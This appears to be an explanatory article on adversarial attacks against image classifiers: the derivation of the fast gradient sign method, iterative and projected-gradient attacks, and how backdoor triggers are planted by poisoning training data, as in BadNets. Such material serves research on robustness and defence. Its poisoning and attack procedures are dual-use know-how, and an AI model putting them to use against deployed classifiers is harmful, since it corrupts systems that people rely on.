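# Fast gradient sign attacks and their reuse as backdoor triggers

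## Image classifiers, loss gradients and two ways to attack them

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an input, usually an image, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it as a single step that moves every pixel value by the same small amount, up or down, whichever increases the model's error. An attacker plants a backdoor, by contrast, during training, and it has no visible effect until an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Later work combined the two, using small computed changes to images either to help a network learn a trigger or as the trigger itself. Most of these backdoors use repeated versions of the FGSM step or related methods rather than the original single step.

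### What a classifier computes

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values and returns one number for each class. A grey-scale digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a list of 28 × 28 = 784 values. A colour picture from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as birds, dogs and frogs, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colour channels, or 3,072 values. Much of the evidence on backdoors comes from these two small datasets. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10. ImageNet, a much larger and harder collection of photographs, appears in only about a fifth of the papers.

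The network's last operation, the softmax, turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one and can be read as probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. The loss measures how far this output is from the right answer. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and 0.1 gives about 2.3.

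Training means finding weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, that make the average loss over the training images small. Networks have too many weights to set by trial and error, so training uses backpropagation. This method applies the chain rule backwards from the loss through each layer and computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight in one pass. The training program then uses these derivatives to move each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with a new batch of images.

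The same backward pass can continue to the pixels, giving the input gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to each input value, with the weights held fixed. If the entry for some pixel is 0.5, raising that pixel's value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. An attacker changes the image to raise the loss, rather than changing the weights to lower it as in training. (An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer instead lowers the loss computed for that label.) FGSM keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and adds $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$ to the image, where $J$ is the loss and $\epsilon$ is the step size.

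### How large a change counts as small

Researchers limit how much an attacker may change an image, because an attacker with no limit could turn a cat into a dog, and the classifier would be right to change its label. The most common limit is on the maximum norm of the change, $\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, which means that no input value may change by more than $\epsilon$.

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and programs often rescale these values to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031 on the rescaled range, lets an attack raise or lower a value by up to eight of the original levels. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, while a red value of 3 can fall only to 0. The limit applies to each value separately, so all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture may change by eight levels at once.

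Goodfellow and colleagues based their choice of norm on the precision of the data. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that. A budget of 8/255 is larger, but the change is still hard to see in most photographs. Budgets are hard to compare across datasets. On MNIST, for example, Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25, or about 64 levels, arguing that each pixel there records little more than whether ink is present.

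Some studies instead limit the Euclidean length of the whole change. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) allowed a length of 300 in pixel levels on CIFAR-10. Within that limit, an attacker can change each of an image's 3,072 values by about 5.4 levels, or change a few pixels by much more.

### Attacks on a finished model and attacks on its training data

An attack at test time changes the model's input without changing the model. The small computed change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. An attack at training time, or poisoning, changes the data from which the model learns. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) divides poisoning attacks by their aim: to raise the model's overall error rate, to cause errors on particular test inputs, or to create a backdoor. In the taxonomy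 of the US standards institute NIST (2025), a backdoor attack is the only one that requires control of both training and test data, because the trigger has to be planted during training and presented again at test time.

Attackers can also gain access in different ways. A developer can collect images from outside repositories, start from a pretrained model that a stranger uploaded, or have another company do all the training. In the last case, the attacker controls the whole training process, which gives them much more power than adding a few images to a public dataset.

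Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. With full ("white-box") access, the attacker has the architecture and weights and can compute input gradients directly. Without it, the attacker can train or download a surrogate model, compute perturbations on that, and hope they transfer, meaning they also work on the real target. A surrogate is nearly necessary for an attacker who can only poison data, because the victim's model does not exist yet when the attacker prepares the images. Cinà and colleagues note that most poisoning attacks without full access use surrogates.

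### The 2013 search and the 2017 patch

Research on test-time attacks against deep networks began with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that made the network output $l$ while keeping every pixel in its valid range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised $c|r| + \mathrm{loss}(x+r, l)$ with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, and searched over the weight $c$. This required a separate optimisation for every image, which was too much computation for routine use in training, but it found a nearly indistinguishable adversarial example for every sample they tried. The changes could also fool other networks. In one MNIST test, perturbations computed on one network and slightly enlarged caused a 43% error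 rate on a network trained on entirely different images, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. Battista Biggio and colleagues independently found a similar gradient-based attack in the same year. Research on backdoors began four years later with Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, which NIST counts as the first backdoor poisoning attack. They were worried that people were increasingly outsourcing the training of networks or downloading ones that were already trained.

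### A backdoor in its simplest form

The BadNets attack on MNIST needs no gradients to design its trigger. Gu and colleagues used either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which they had checked is always dark in the original images. They copied a random share of the training images, stamped the trigger on the copies, changed the labels to the ones they wanted the network to output, and added the copies to the training set before training the network. At test time, anyone who stamps the same pixels on a new digit makes the network output the attackers' chosen label.

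Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, write the stamping operation as

$$T(x) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p,$$

where the mask $m$ is 1 at the pixels that the trigger covers and 0 elsewhere, $p$ holds the pattern, and $\odot$ multiplies position by position. The picture stays as it was outside the mask, and inside it the pattern replaces the picture.

Ordinary training then makes the network respond to the trigger. On the stamped copies, the bright pixels predict the label perfectly but the shape of the digit does not, so weights that respond to those pixels lower the loss. Gu and colleagues found that some filters in the network's first layer appeared to detect only the trigger.

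In the most demanding version of the attack, the network was trained to classify each stamped digit as the next digit up. It did so for more than 99% of stamped images. Its average error on unaltered images was 0.48%, slightly lower than the 0.50% of a normally trained network, so a user who tested it on clean data would not have noticed the attack. The attack still succeeded when stamped images made up only 10% of the training set.

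A second experiment used American traffic signs and three stickers: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. Depending on the sticker, the backdoored networks classified 90% to 94% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The attacker in these results controlled the training. In some of the MNIST trials, Gu and colleagues changed the step size or the batch size to make the poisoned training converge, which someone who can only contribute images could not do. Turner and colleagues repeated the attack without this control, using a standard network and an unmodified training procedure on CIFAR-10, and about 75 poisoned images out of 50,000 were enough. The attack also works on models other than neural networks. *Empirical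 Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested models including random forests and linear support vector machines on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, and the backdoor succeeded on 96.7% to 100% of triggered images across all conditions. Any model that can learn a reliable correlation seems to be vulnerable.

### How researchers measure a backdoor

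The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Authors calculate it over either one class or the whole training set, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which. For example, CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its 10 classes, so altering 300 images in one class is a rate of 6% for that class and 0.6% for the whole set.

BadNets is a dirty-label attack because its stamped images carry wrong labels, which make it effective but also easy to spot. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to score a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, while a random 300 would include fewer than one on average. A person looking at the poisoned images can see at once that the labels are wrong.

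In a clean-label attack the altered images keep their correct labels, so checking for mislabelled images is much less effective. But stamping the patch on images of the target class rarely works by itself. Even when a quarter of the target class was stamped, the attack passed 50% success for only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The network can already classify these images from their ordinary content, so training does little to make it rely on the patch. One remedy is to perturb the images before stamping them, which makes their ordinary content harder to learn from.

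Two numbers describe the finished model. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the attacker's target class $t$, counting only images that do not belong there already. In the notation of *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025), with $\hat{y}$ for the predicted label and $T$ for the stamping operation, it is

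$$\mathbb{P}\left[\hat{y}(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\right].$$

Some definitions omit the condition $y \neq t$, including the one that Abad and colleagues give. Without it, a trigger that did nothing would still score 10% on a perfect classifier if the test set had ten classes of equal size.

A high success rate does not by itself prove that the poisoning worked, because the trigger might disturb any model. Applying the same trigger to a model trained without poison provides a baseline. Gu and colleagues did something close to this in a version of the traffic-sign attack that aimed at random wrong labels. The trigger, a yellow square, lowered the clean network's average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because it hid part of the sign. The backdoored network's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 1.3%. The square alone therefore accounts for a loss of about eight points, and the backdoor for nearly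 all the rest.

### Why a perturbation might serve as a trigger

The link between a corner patch and the class it triggers is arbitrary, and the network learns it only because the attacker supplied the examples. If an adversarial perturbation pushes images towards "bird" on a trained model, however, that model already treats the perturbation as evidence for "bird". *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes both kinds of attack as adding a feature that causes the model to produce a certain output. The test-time attacker has to find such a feature by analysing the model, while the backdoor attacker creates one during training.

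There is reason to expect that a new network would learn a feature found in an old one, though this has to be tested. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers use any signal that predicts the label, including faint patterns that people cannot see, and that separately trained models tend to find similar ones. On that view, a network trained on many images labelled "bird" that contain such a pattern should learn it readily. The attacker's trigger would also be much harder to see than a Post-it note.

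An ordinary adversarial perturbation is hard to reuse as a backdoor trigger because it fits one image and the model used to compute it. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) defines a backdoor trigger as one that should work on any input and any model trained on the poisoned data. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) credits Zhong and colleagues with one solution, which is to compute a universal perturbation, a single fixed change that works on most images, and poison the training set with it. But such a trigger may also fool models that nobody has poisoned, so the clean-model baseline matters far more than it does for a patch in the corner.

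## How a single signed gradient step is derived

The FGSM formula relies on one approximation, that a smooth loss function is almost linear over a short enough distance. Finding the largest value of a linear function inside a box requires no search.

### From the loss to the signed step

Write $J(x)$ for the loss on an image $x$ with its correct label, and $g=\nabla_x J(x)$ for the input gradient, which has one entry $g_i$ for each of the $n$ input values. The attacker wants the change $\eta$ that makes $J(x+\eta)$ as large as possible, with no entry of $\eta$ larger than $\epsilon$ in size. This problem is hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the loss with its first-order Taylor approximation:

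$$J(x+\eta)\approx J(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\eta_i .$$

The term $J(x)$ does not depend on $\eta$, so only the sum matters. Because the budget limits each input value separately, the attacker can choose every $\eta_i$ without regard to the others. If $g_i$ is positive, the best choice is $+\epsilon$, and if it is negative, the best choice is $-\epsilon$. Either way the product $g_i\eta_i$ equals $\epsilon|g_i|$. Where $g_i$ is exactly zero, no change helps, and the sign function returns 0 and leaves the pixel alone. Together these choices give

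$$\eta^*=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,\eta_i^*=\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|g_i|=\epsilon\|g\|_1 .$$

To first order, the loss rises by the budget times the L1 norm of the gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The attacker needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network to compute the step.

The L1 norm appears here because it is the dual of the maximum norm, which the budget uses. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that the first-order gain is $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the gradient, where the dual is taken of the norm used to measure the perturbation. The same identity also helps describe training on perturbed images. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) shows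 that for two-layer networks, in the limit of infinite width and a vanishing budget, such training adds a penalty on the average L1 norm of the input gradients.

### Targeted steps, valid pixels and Euclidean budgets

To aim for a particular wrong label $t$, the attacker uses the gradient of that label's loss and subtracts the step:

$$x'=x-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,t)\big).$$

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) writes FGSM in this form and stresses that it is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest possible perturbation. The step changes every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the full $\epsilon$, even when a tenth of that would have changed the label.

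Some of the new values may fall outside the valid range. If that range is 0 to 1, the attacker clips them, setting any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1. The clipped step has a smaller gain, but it is still the best one under the linear approximation because the valid range also limits each pixel separately. A pixel already at 0 with a negative gradient entry cannot move at all, and many MNIST pixels are in that position because nearly all of them are close to 0 or 1.

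A Euclidean budget, $\|\eta\|_2\le\epsilon_2$, leads to a different step. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $g\cdot\eta$ is at most $\|g\|_2\|\eta\|_2$, and it reaches that value only when $\eta$ points in the same direction as $g$. The best change is therefore

$$\eta^*=\epsilon_2\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},$$

with a first-order gain of $\epsilon_2\|g\|_2$. A pixel whose gradient entry is ten times larger now receives ten times the change. Clipping can waste part of this budget, since the length it removes from one pixel could have gone to another.

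### A worked example with 3,072 inputs

Take a linear classifier for CIFAR-10-sized images. It computes a score $w\cdot x+b$ from 3,072 input values, and each weight is either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$. The budget is 8/255, or about 0.0314. Changing one input by this amount moves the score by only 0.000314. A signed step makes all 3,072 of these movements go the same way, and the total is

$$3072\times 0.01\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx 0.96 .$$

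Now suppose that the attacker changes every input by the same amount but chooses each sign by tossing a coin. The movements mostly cancel. Their average is zero and their standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{3072}\times 0.01\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx 0.017,$$

about 55 times less than the signed step achieves. Both perturbations have the same maximum norm and the same Euclidean length. If the score started at 0.5, which logistic regression converts to a probability of 62%, the signed step against it would lower the probability to 39%. A typical random change would move it by less than half a percentage point.

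With $n$ weights of average size $m$, the signed step moves the score by $\epsilon m n$. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the change in score can grow in proportion to the number of inputs while the largest change to any pixel stays the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this estimate by accounting for a network's initial weights, which are usually given a typical size proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ to keep the signals inside the network at a steady strength. The change in score then grows as $\sqrt{n}$. For a single linear unit with weights of size $1/\sqrt{n}$, a signed step of 8/255 moves the score by about 1.7 with 3,072 inputs and by about 12 with the 150,528 inputs of a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

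### Why the step is exact for logistic regression

Logistic regression separates two classes with a linear score. If the labels are $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, its loss is

$$J(x)=\log\!\big(1+e^{-y(w\cdot x+b)}\big).$$

This loss depends on the image only through the score, and it rises whenever $y(w\cdot x+b)$ falls. The allowed change that lowers this quantity the most therefore raises the loss the most. That change is $-\epsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which lowers the quantity by exactly $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. It is also the FGSM step, because the input gradient is a positive multiple of $-yw$ at every image with label $y$. Before clipping, the result holds for any budget, and recomputing the gradient partway through would not change any signs.

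With two classes, the linear approximation gives the exact choice of perturbation but underestimates the new loss, because the loss curves upward. If $y(w\cdot x+b)$ is 2 and the step lowers it by 4, the approximation puts the new loss at about 0.60, but the true value is 2.13. With three or more classes, the choice of direction may not be exact either. The gradient of the softmax loss is a mixture of all the classes' weight vectors in proportions that depend on the current probabilities, so some of its signs can change during the step.

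Goodfellow and colleagues tried the two-class case on MNIST 3s and 7s. Their logistic regression model misclassified 1.6% of the original digits and 99% of the digits perturbed with a budget of 0.25.

### The attack results of 2014

The same paper gave results for models with more classes and more layers. On MNIST, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and a budget of 0.25, a shallow softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the perturbed test digits, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

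On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.1, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% and assigned an average probability of 96.6% to the wrong labels. Preprocessing had given the image values a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so a budget of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the pixel range. The CIFAR-10 figure is therefore not directly comparable with later results at 8/255.

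The paper's ImageNet example used a much smaller budget of 0.007, which equals the smallest step of an 8-bit image after conversion to the network's input scale. With this budget, FGSM changed the label that GoogLeNet gave to a photograph. The example covers only one picture, so it doesn't give an error rate.

### The claim that linearity is to blame

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a deep network's near-linearity, combined with thousands of inputs, is enough to produce adversarial examples. Designers choose components such as rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, partly because near-linear networks are easier to train. Earlier researchers had suspected that adversarial examples arose because deep networks were too non-linear. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that the examples might lie in tiny pockets, so rare that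 a test set almost never contains one but spread so densely that one lies near every image.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* presented the success of this linear step, which takes little computation, as its main evidence that adversarial examples result from models behaving linearly. The paper also varied $\epsilon$ to move a single MNIST digit along the signed direction. The class scores before the softmax changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong prediction stayed the same over a wide range of $\epsilon$, which would not happen if adversarial examples lay only in tiny isolated pockets.

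"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested other explanations. An attack on the averaged output of twelve networks still produced a 91.1% error rate. A generative model, which learns what the digits look like as well as their labels, had an error rate of 97.5%. A radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near a learned central point, misclassified 55.4% of the perturbed digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%. These results fit the linear explanation, though a radial basis function network differs from the others in more than its linearity, and it generalises poorly.

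### The boundary-tilting objection

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, accepted that linear models can have adversarial examples but argued that linearity is not enough to cause them. They first argued that raising the input dimension increases both the effect of a perturbation and the ordinary score $w\cdot x$, so the ratio between them need not change.

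To test this, they enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a wide gap between two classes, at each size. Both models had a 2.7% error rate. Making the models misclassify 99% of the test digits took a perturbation of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. That is about the same change per pixel, so having more than fifty times as many pixels did not make the classifier easier to fool.

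Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later found that convolutional networks did become more vulnerable, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, when they enlarged CIFAR-10 images by copying neighbouring pixels, up to 256 pixels per side. Accuracy on clean images stayed the same. A difference in how the weights scale could reconcile the two findings. When an enlarged image contains $k$ copies of each pixel, a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights can divide each weight by $k$, which leaves $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ unchanged. In a network with standard starting weights, the gradient entries shrink only by about $\sqrt{k}$. Strong enough robust training weakened the dependence on image size and eventually removed it. High dimension alone is therefore not enough to make a model vulnerable, because the effect also depends on how the weights are set and trained.

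Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classification problem without adversarial examples. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine learned to use only the right half. Moving an image along the gradient until its label changed turned the right half from black through grey to white, so a person would agree with the new label.

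Their own explanation starts from the observation that natural images vary a great deal in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. Tilting a classifier's boundary along a direction in which the data barely vary has little effect on its accuracy, but may bring the boundary very close to the images. In one of their calculations, where the variance in one direction is a millionth of the variance in the other, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the label of only 0.2% of the points.

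Overfitting can produce this tilt. On the MNIST 3s and 7s, a strong penalty on large weights kept the classifier within about 4° of the line joining the average images of the two classes. With a weak penalty, the angle rose to about 83°, and much smaller perturbations that resembled random noise were enough to fool the classifier. Tanay and Griffin suspected that deep networks have a non-linear version of this problem, but they had not shown it and did not know how to regularise deep networks well enough to prevent it. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training on adversarial examples removes this tilt.

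The objection challenges the claim that near-linearity explains why the boundary lies so close to the data. It does not affect the derivation of FGSM, because a tilted flat boundary is still linear and a signed step crosses it easily.

### What later work concluded

Some later results support the linear account. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that a single step along the gradient, without taking signs, very probably reverses the output of a two-layer network with random weights. The step is shorter than the input by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$. The gradient hardly changes even over much longer distances, so the network is nearly linear where the attack takes place. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the single-step result to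 a wider range of activation functions. Both proofs concern untrained networks, but *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves a similar near-linearity for networks trained on one kind of artificial data.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested trained networks on CIFAR-10 and found, across several training methods, an almost one-to-one relation between the average size of a network's input gradients and its vulnerability, even when the attack took several steps. They concluded that vulnerability is largely a first-order effect. Their attack budget was 0.5% of the pixel range, or just over one of the 256 levels. At 8/255, a budget about six times larger, curvature can have a larger effect.

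Curvature matters in practice. Attacks that recompute the gradient after each small step succeed more often than FGSM, which would not happen if the loss were linear across the whole budget. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, cite this as evidence against a purely linear explanation. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) makes the same point and notes that forcing a classifier to be more linear around its training images can make it more robust. This fits the view that vulnerability depends on the size of the gradient rather than on linearity itself, because a linear function with a gentle slope is hard to attack.

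There is no generally accepted explanation for why standard training produces such large gradients. Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to predictive patterns that people cannot see. Salvatore and colleagues attribute them to the shape of the region that a network confidently assigns to one class. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, this region extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, so almost any image lies close to it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions of lower dimension, but this correlation doesn't show which property causes the other.

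Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that networks are vulnerable because they store more features than they have neurons. The features then overlap slightly, so an attacker can activate many of them a little to produce a large false signal in another. This resembles the sum in the worked example, with overlapping features in place of pixels. In small artificial networks, increasing the overlap generally increased vulnerability, and training against attacks reduced the overlap. In ResNet18, a standard image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of robustness on overlap, which they had to measure indirectly.

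The safest reading of this evidence is that near-linearity explains why a single gradient step often works, but does not by itself explain why networks are so sensitive. This is a narrower conclusion than the 2014 claim.

### What the sign discards

FGSM moves a pixel with a gradient entry of 0.001 just as far as one with an entry of 1. The derivation shows that, under the linear approximation and a maximum-norm budget, no allowed change raises the loss more than these equal-sized steps. When the approximation fails, a small gradient entry can change sign during the step, and moving that pixel further then lowers the loss.

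The signed step also points away from the direction in which the loss rises fastest per unit of Euclidean length. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, give the angle $\theta$ between the gradient and its sign:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\|g\|_1}{\sqrt{n}\,\|g\|_2}.$$

The angle between the gradient and its sign is zero when all the gradient's entries have the same size, as in the worked example. If the entries follow a normal distribution, the angle is about 37°. In Cheng and colleagues' two-pixel illustration, the gradient is $(0.5, 0.1)$, its sign is $(1, 1)$, and the angle is 33.7°.

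Cheng and colleagues keep the magnitudes by stretching the gradient to the same Euclidean length as the signed vector and clipping the result if it leaves the budget. In the illustration, the stretched gradient is about $(1.39, 0.28)$. For a small step that needs no clipping, it gains 0.72 per unit of step size, compared with 0.60 for the sign. But if the first step already uses the whole budget, clipping cuts the vector to $(1, 0.28)$ and the gain falls to 0.53, less than the sign's. Keeping the magnitudes is therefore more promising for attacks that take many small steps. Cheng and colleagues mainly changed such attacks, and reported that success against unseen models rose by 9.5% on average and by up to 27.5%. A second version of their method chooses the scale to limit how many pixels need clipping.

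*Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examines why removing the sign often makes a repeated attack weaker. It compares versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps and clips the total change to the budget after each one. The target was a robustly trained CIFAR-10 network, and the budget was 8/255. After seven signed steps, 86.9% of the pixel changes had reached the limit and the network classified 43.19% of the test images correctly. With raw gradients, only 59.1% had reached the limit and accuracy was 44.54%, so the attack was slightly weaker. Many pixels had barely moved, and clipping after every step had erased much of the magnitude information in the others.

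Yang and colleagues then kept an unclipped running total of the raw gradients and clipped only the copy they fed to the network. This lowered accuracy to 42.88%, a little below the result for signed steps. Across their other tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the advantage over signed steps was usually less than one percentage point. Raw gradients also need more tuning, because their scale varies from model to model. The researchers searched step sizes from 1 to more than 10,000 for the raw versions, but only from 0.2 to 2 times the budget for signed steps.

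## Repeated signed steps and what they add

When the loss function is curved within the perturbation budget, a single signed step can overshoot a better point or push some pixels in the wrong direction. Taking several smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one reduces both errors but requires more computation.

### Where a single step goes wrong

Suppose that changing one pixel by $d$ changes the loss by $d(1-d)$, and that the budget is 1. The derivative, $1-2d$, is 1 at the start, so FGSM raises the pixel by the full budget to $d=1$, where the change in loss is zero. With steps of 0.25, the attack moves to 0.25, where the derivative is still positive, and then to 0.5, where the derivative is zero. It stops there with a gain of 0.25, the maximum.

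With more than one pixel, the best direction for one can depend on how far another has moved. Let two pixels change by $a$ and $b$, again with a budget of 1, and let the loss change by

$$a+0.5b-2ab .$$

The gradient at the start is $(1, 0.5)$, so FGSM raises both pixels by 1, and the loss falls by 0.5. An attack that takes steps of 0.25 also raises both pixels at first. But the gradient entry for the second pixel is $0.5-2a$, where $a$ is the change in the first pixel. This entry turns negative once $a$ passes 0.25, and the attack then lowers the second pixel. After seven steps, $a=1$, the change in the second pixel is $b=-1$, and the loss has risen by 2.5, the largest gain possible within the budget.

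Both attacks end with every pixel changed by the maximum allowed amount, and they differ only in the sign of one change. Real perturbations behave similarly. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, most pixel changes reached the limit within a few signed steps, so much of the benefit of extra steps must come from correcting signs.

### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the first widely used repeated version of FGSM, the basic iterative method. It starts at the original image, $x_0=x$, and repeats

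$$x_{k+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k,y))\big\},$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of each small step and $y$ is the correct label. The clipping operation returns every value to within $\epsilon$ of the original image and to the valid range from 0 to 255. It always compares the result with the original image, not with the previous step, so the total change cannot grow past the budget.

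Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by one level per step and took $\min(\epsilon+4,\,1.25\epsilon)$ steps for a budget of $\epsilon$ levels, which gives 10 steps for a budget of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16. They chose this rule by judgement, to give a pixel enough steps to reach the edge of the budget, with a few left over, while keeping the computation manageable.

Their second method aims for a particular wrong label. ImageNet has many similar classes, and an attack that makes a network confuse two breeds of sled dog is not very interesting. The iterative least-likely-class method therefore picks the label $y_{LL}$ to which the network gives the lowest probability on the original image, and steps towards it:

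$$x_{k+1}=\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_k-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k,y_{LL}))\big\}.$$

The three researchers compared these methods on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, using all 50,000 validation images. FGSM halved the network's accuracy with a budget of 2 levels, but increasing the budget to 32 barely reduced accuracy further. Accuracy then fell towards zero as the budget grew to 128, by which point the noise had also made the pictures unrecognisable to people. The basic iterative method did better than FGSM for budgets below about 48 levels, and the least-likely-class method made the network misclassify most images even with a small budget.

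### Projected gradient descent

The version that became standard is PGD, which applies an old technique for optimisation under constraints. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it to search for the change $\delta$ that maximises the loss within the allowed set $S$:

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k,y))\big).$$

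Projected gradient descent (PGD) increases the loss, and "descent" refers to the negative of the loss. The projection $\Pi$ moves a point to the nearest allowed one, which for a maximum-norm budget is the same clipping that the basic iterative method uses. The only real difference is that PGD starts at a random point within the budget instead of at the original image. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore warn in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that running both attacks adds little to a test.

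A random start matters because the loss can have several peaks. In the two-pixel example, an attack that starts at $a=-0.5$, $b=0.75$ climbs to $a=-1$, $b=1$ and stops there with a gain of 1.5. No small step from that corner helps, although the opposite corner has a gain of 2.5. An attacker can restart from several random points and keep the best result.

To test how much the starting point matters on real networks, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points for individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different peaks, about as far apart as random points within the budget, but the loss at those peaks was nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. Some of the perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image. Under the linear approximation, such a perturbation would lower the loss, so FGSM could never produce it.

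Because the peak values were similar, the researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better solutions than PGD. If so, a network that withstood PGD should withstand all such attacks. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own networks but badly for many others, partly because it depends on the attacker choosing suitable settings and a suitable loss.

### Step size, number of steps and restarts

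An attack with a fixed number of steps cannot cross the allowed region if the steps are too small, and it can jump back and forth over a peak in the loss if they are too large. With a step of 0.4 in the one-pixel example, the attack alternates between 0.4 and 0.8 and never raises the loss by more than 0.24.

On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01. A pixel can therefore move 0.4 in total, enough to reach either limit from its original value but not to cross from one limit to the other. On CIFAR-10, their strongest attack took 20 steps of 2 levels with a budget of 8, enough to cross from one limit to the other more than twice. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) gives a quarter of the budget as the common step size and takes up to 100 steps.

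Each step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, so running time grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) timed attacks on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches, and recorded 0.51 seconds for FGSM, 2.09 for five steps of PGD and 4.04 for ten. Restarts multiply the computation further, so running 100 steps from each of 20 starting points takes 2,000 gradient computations per image.

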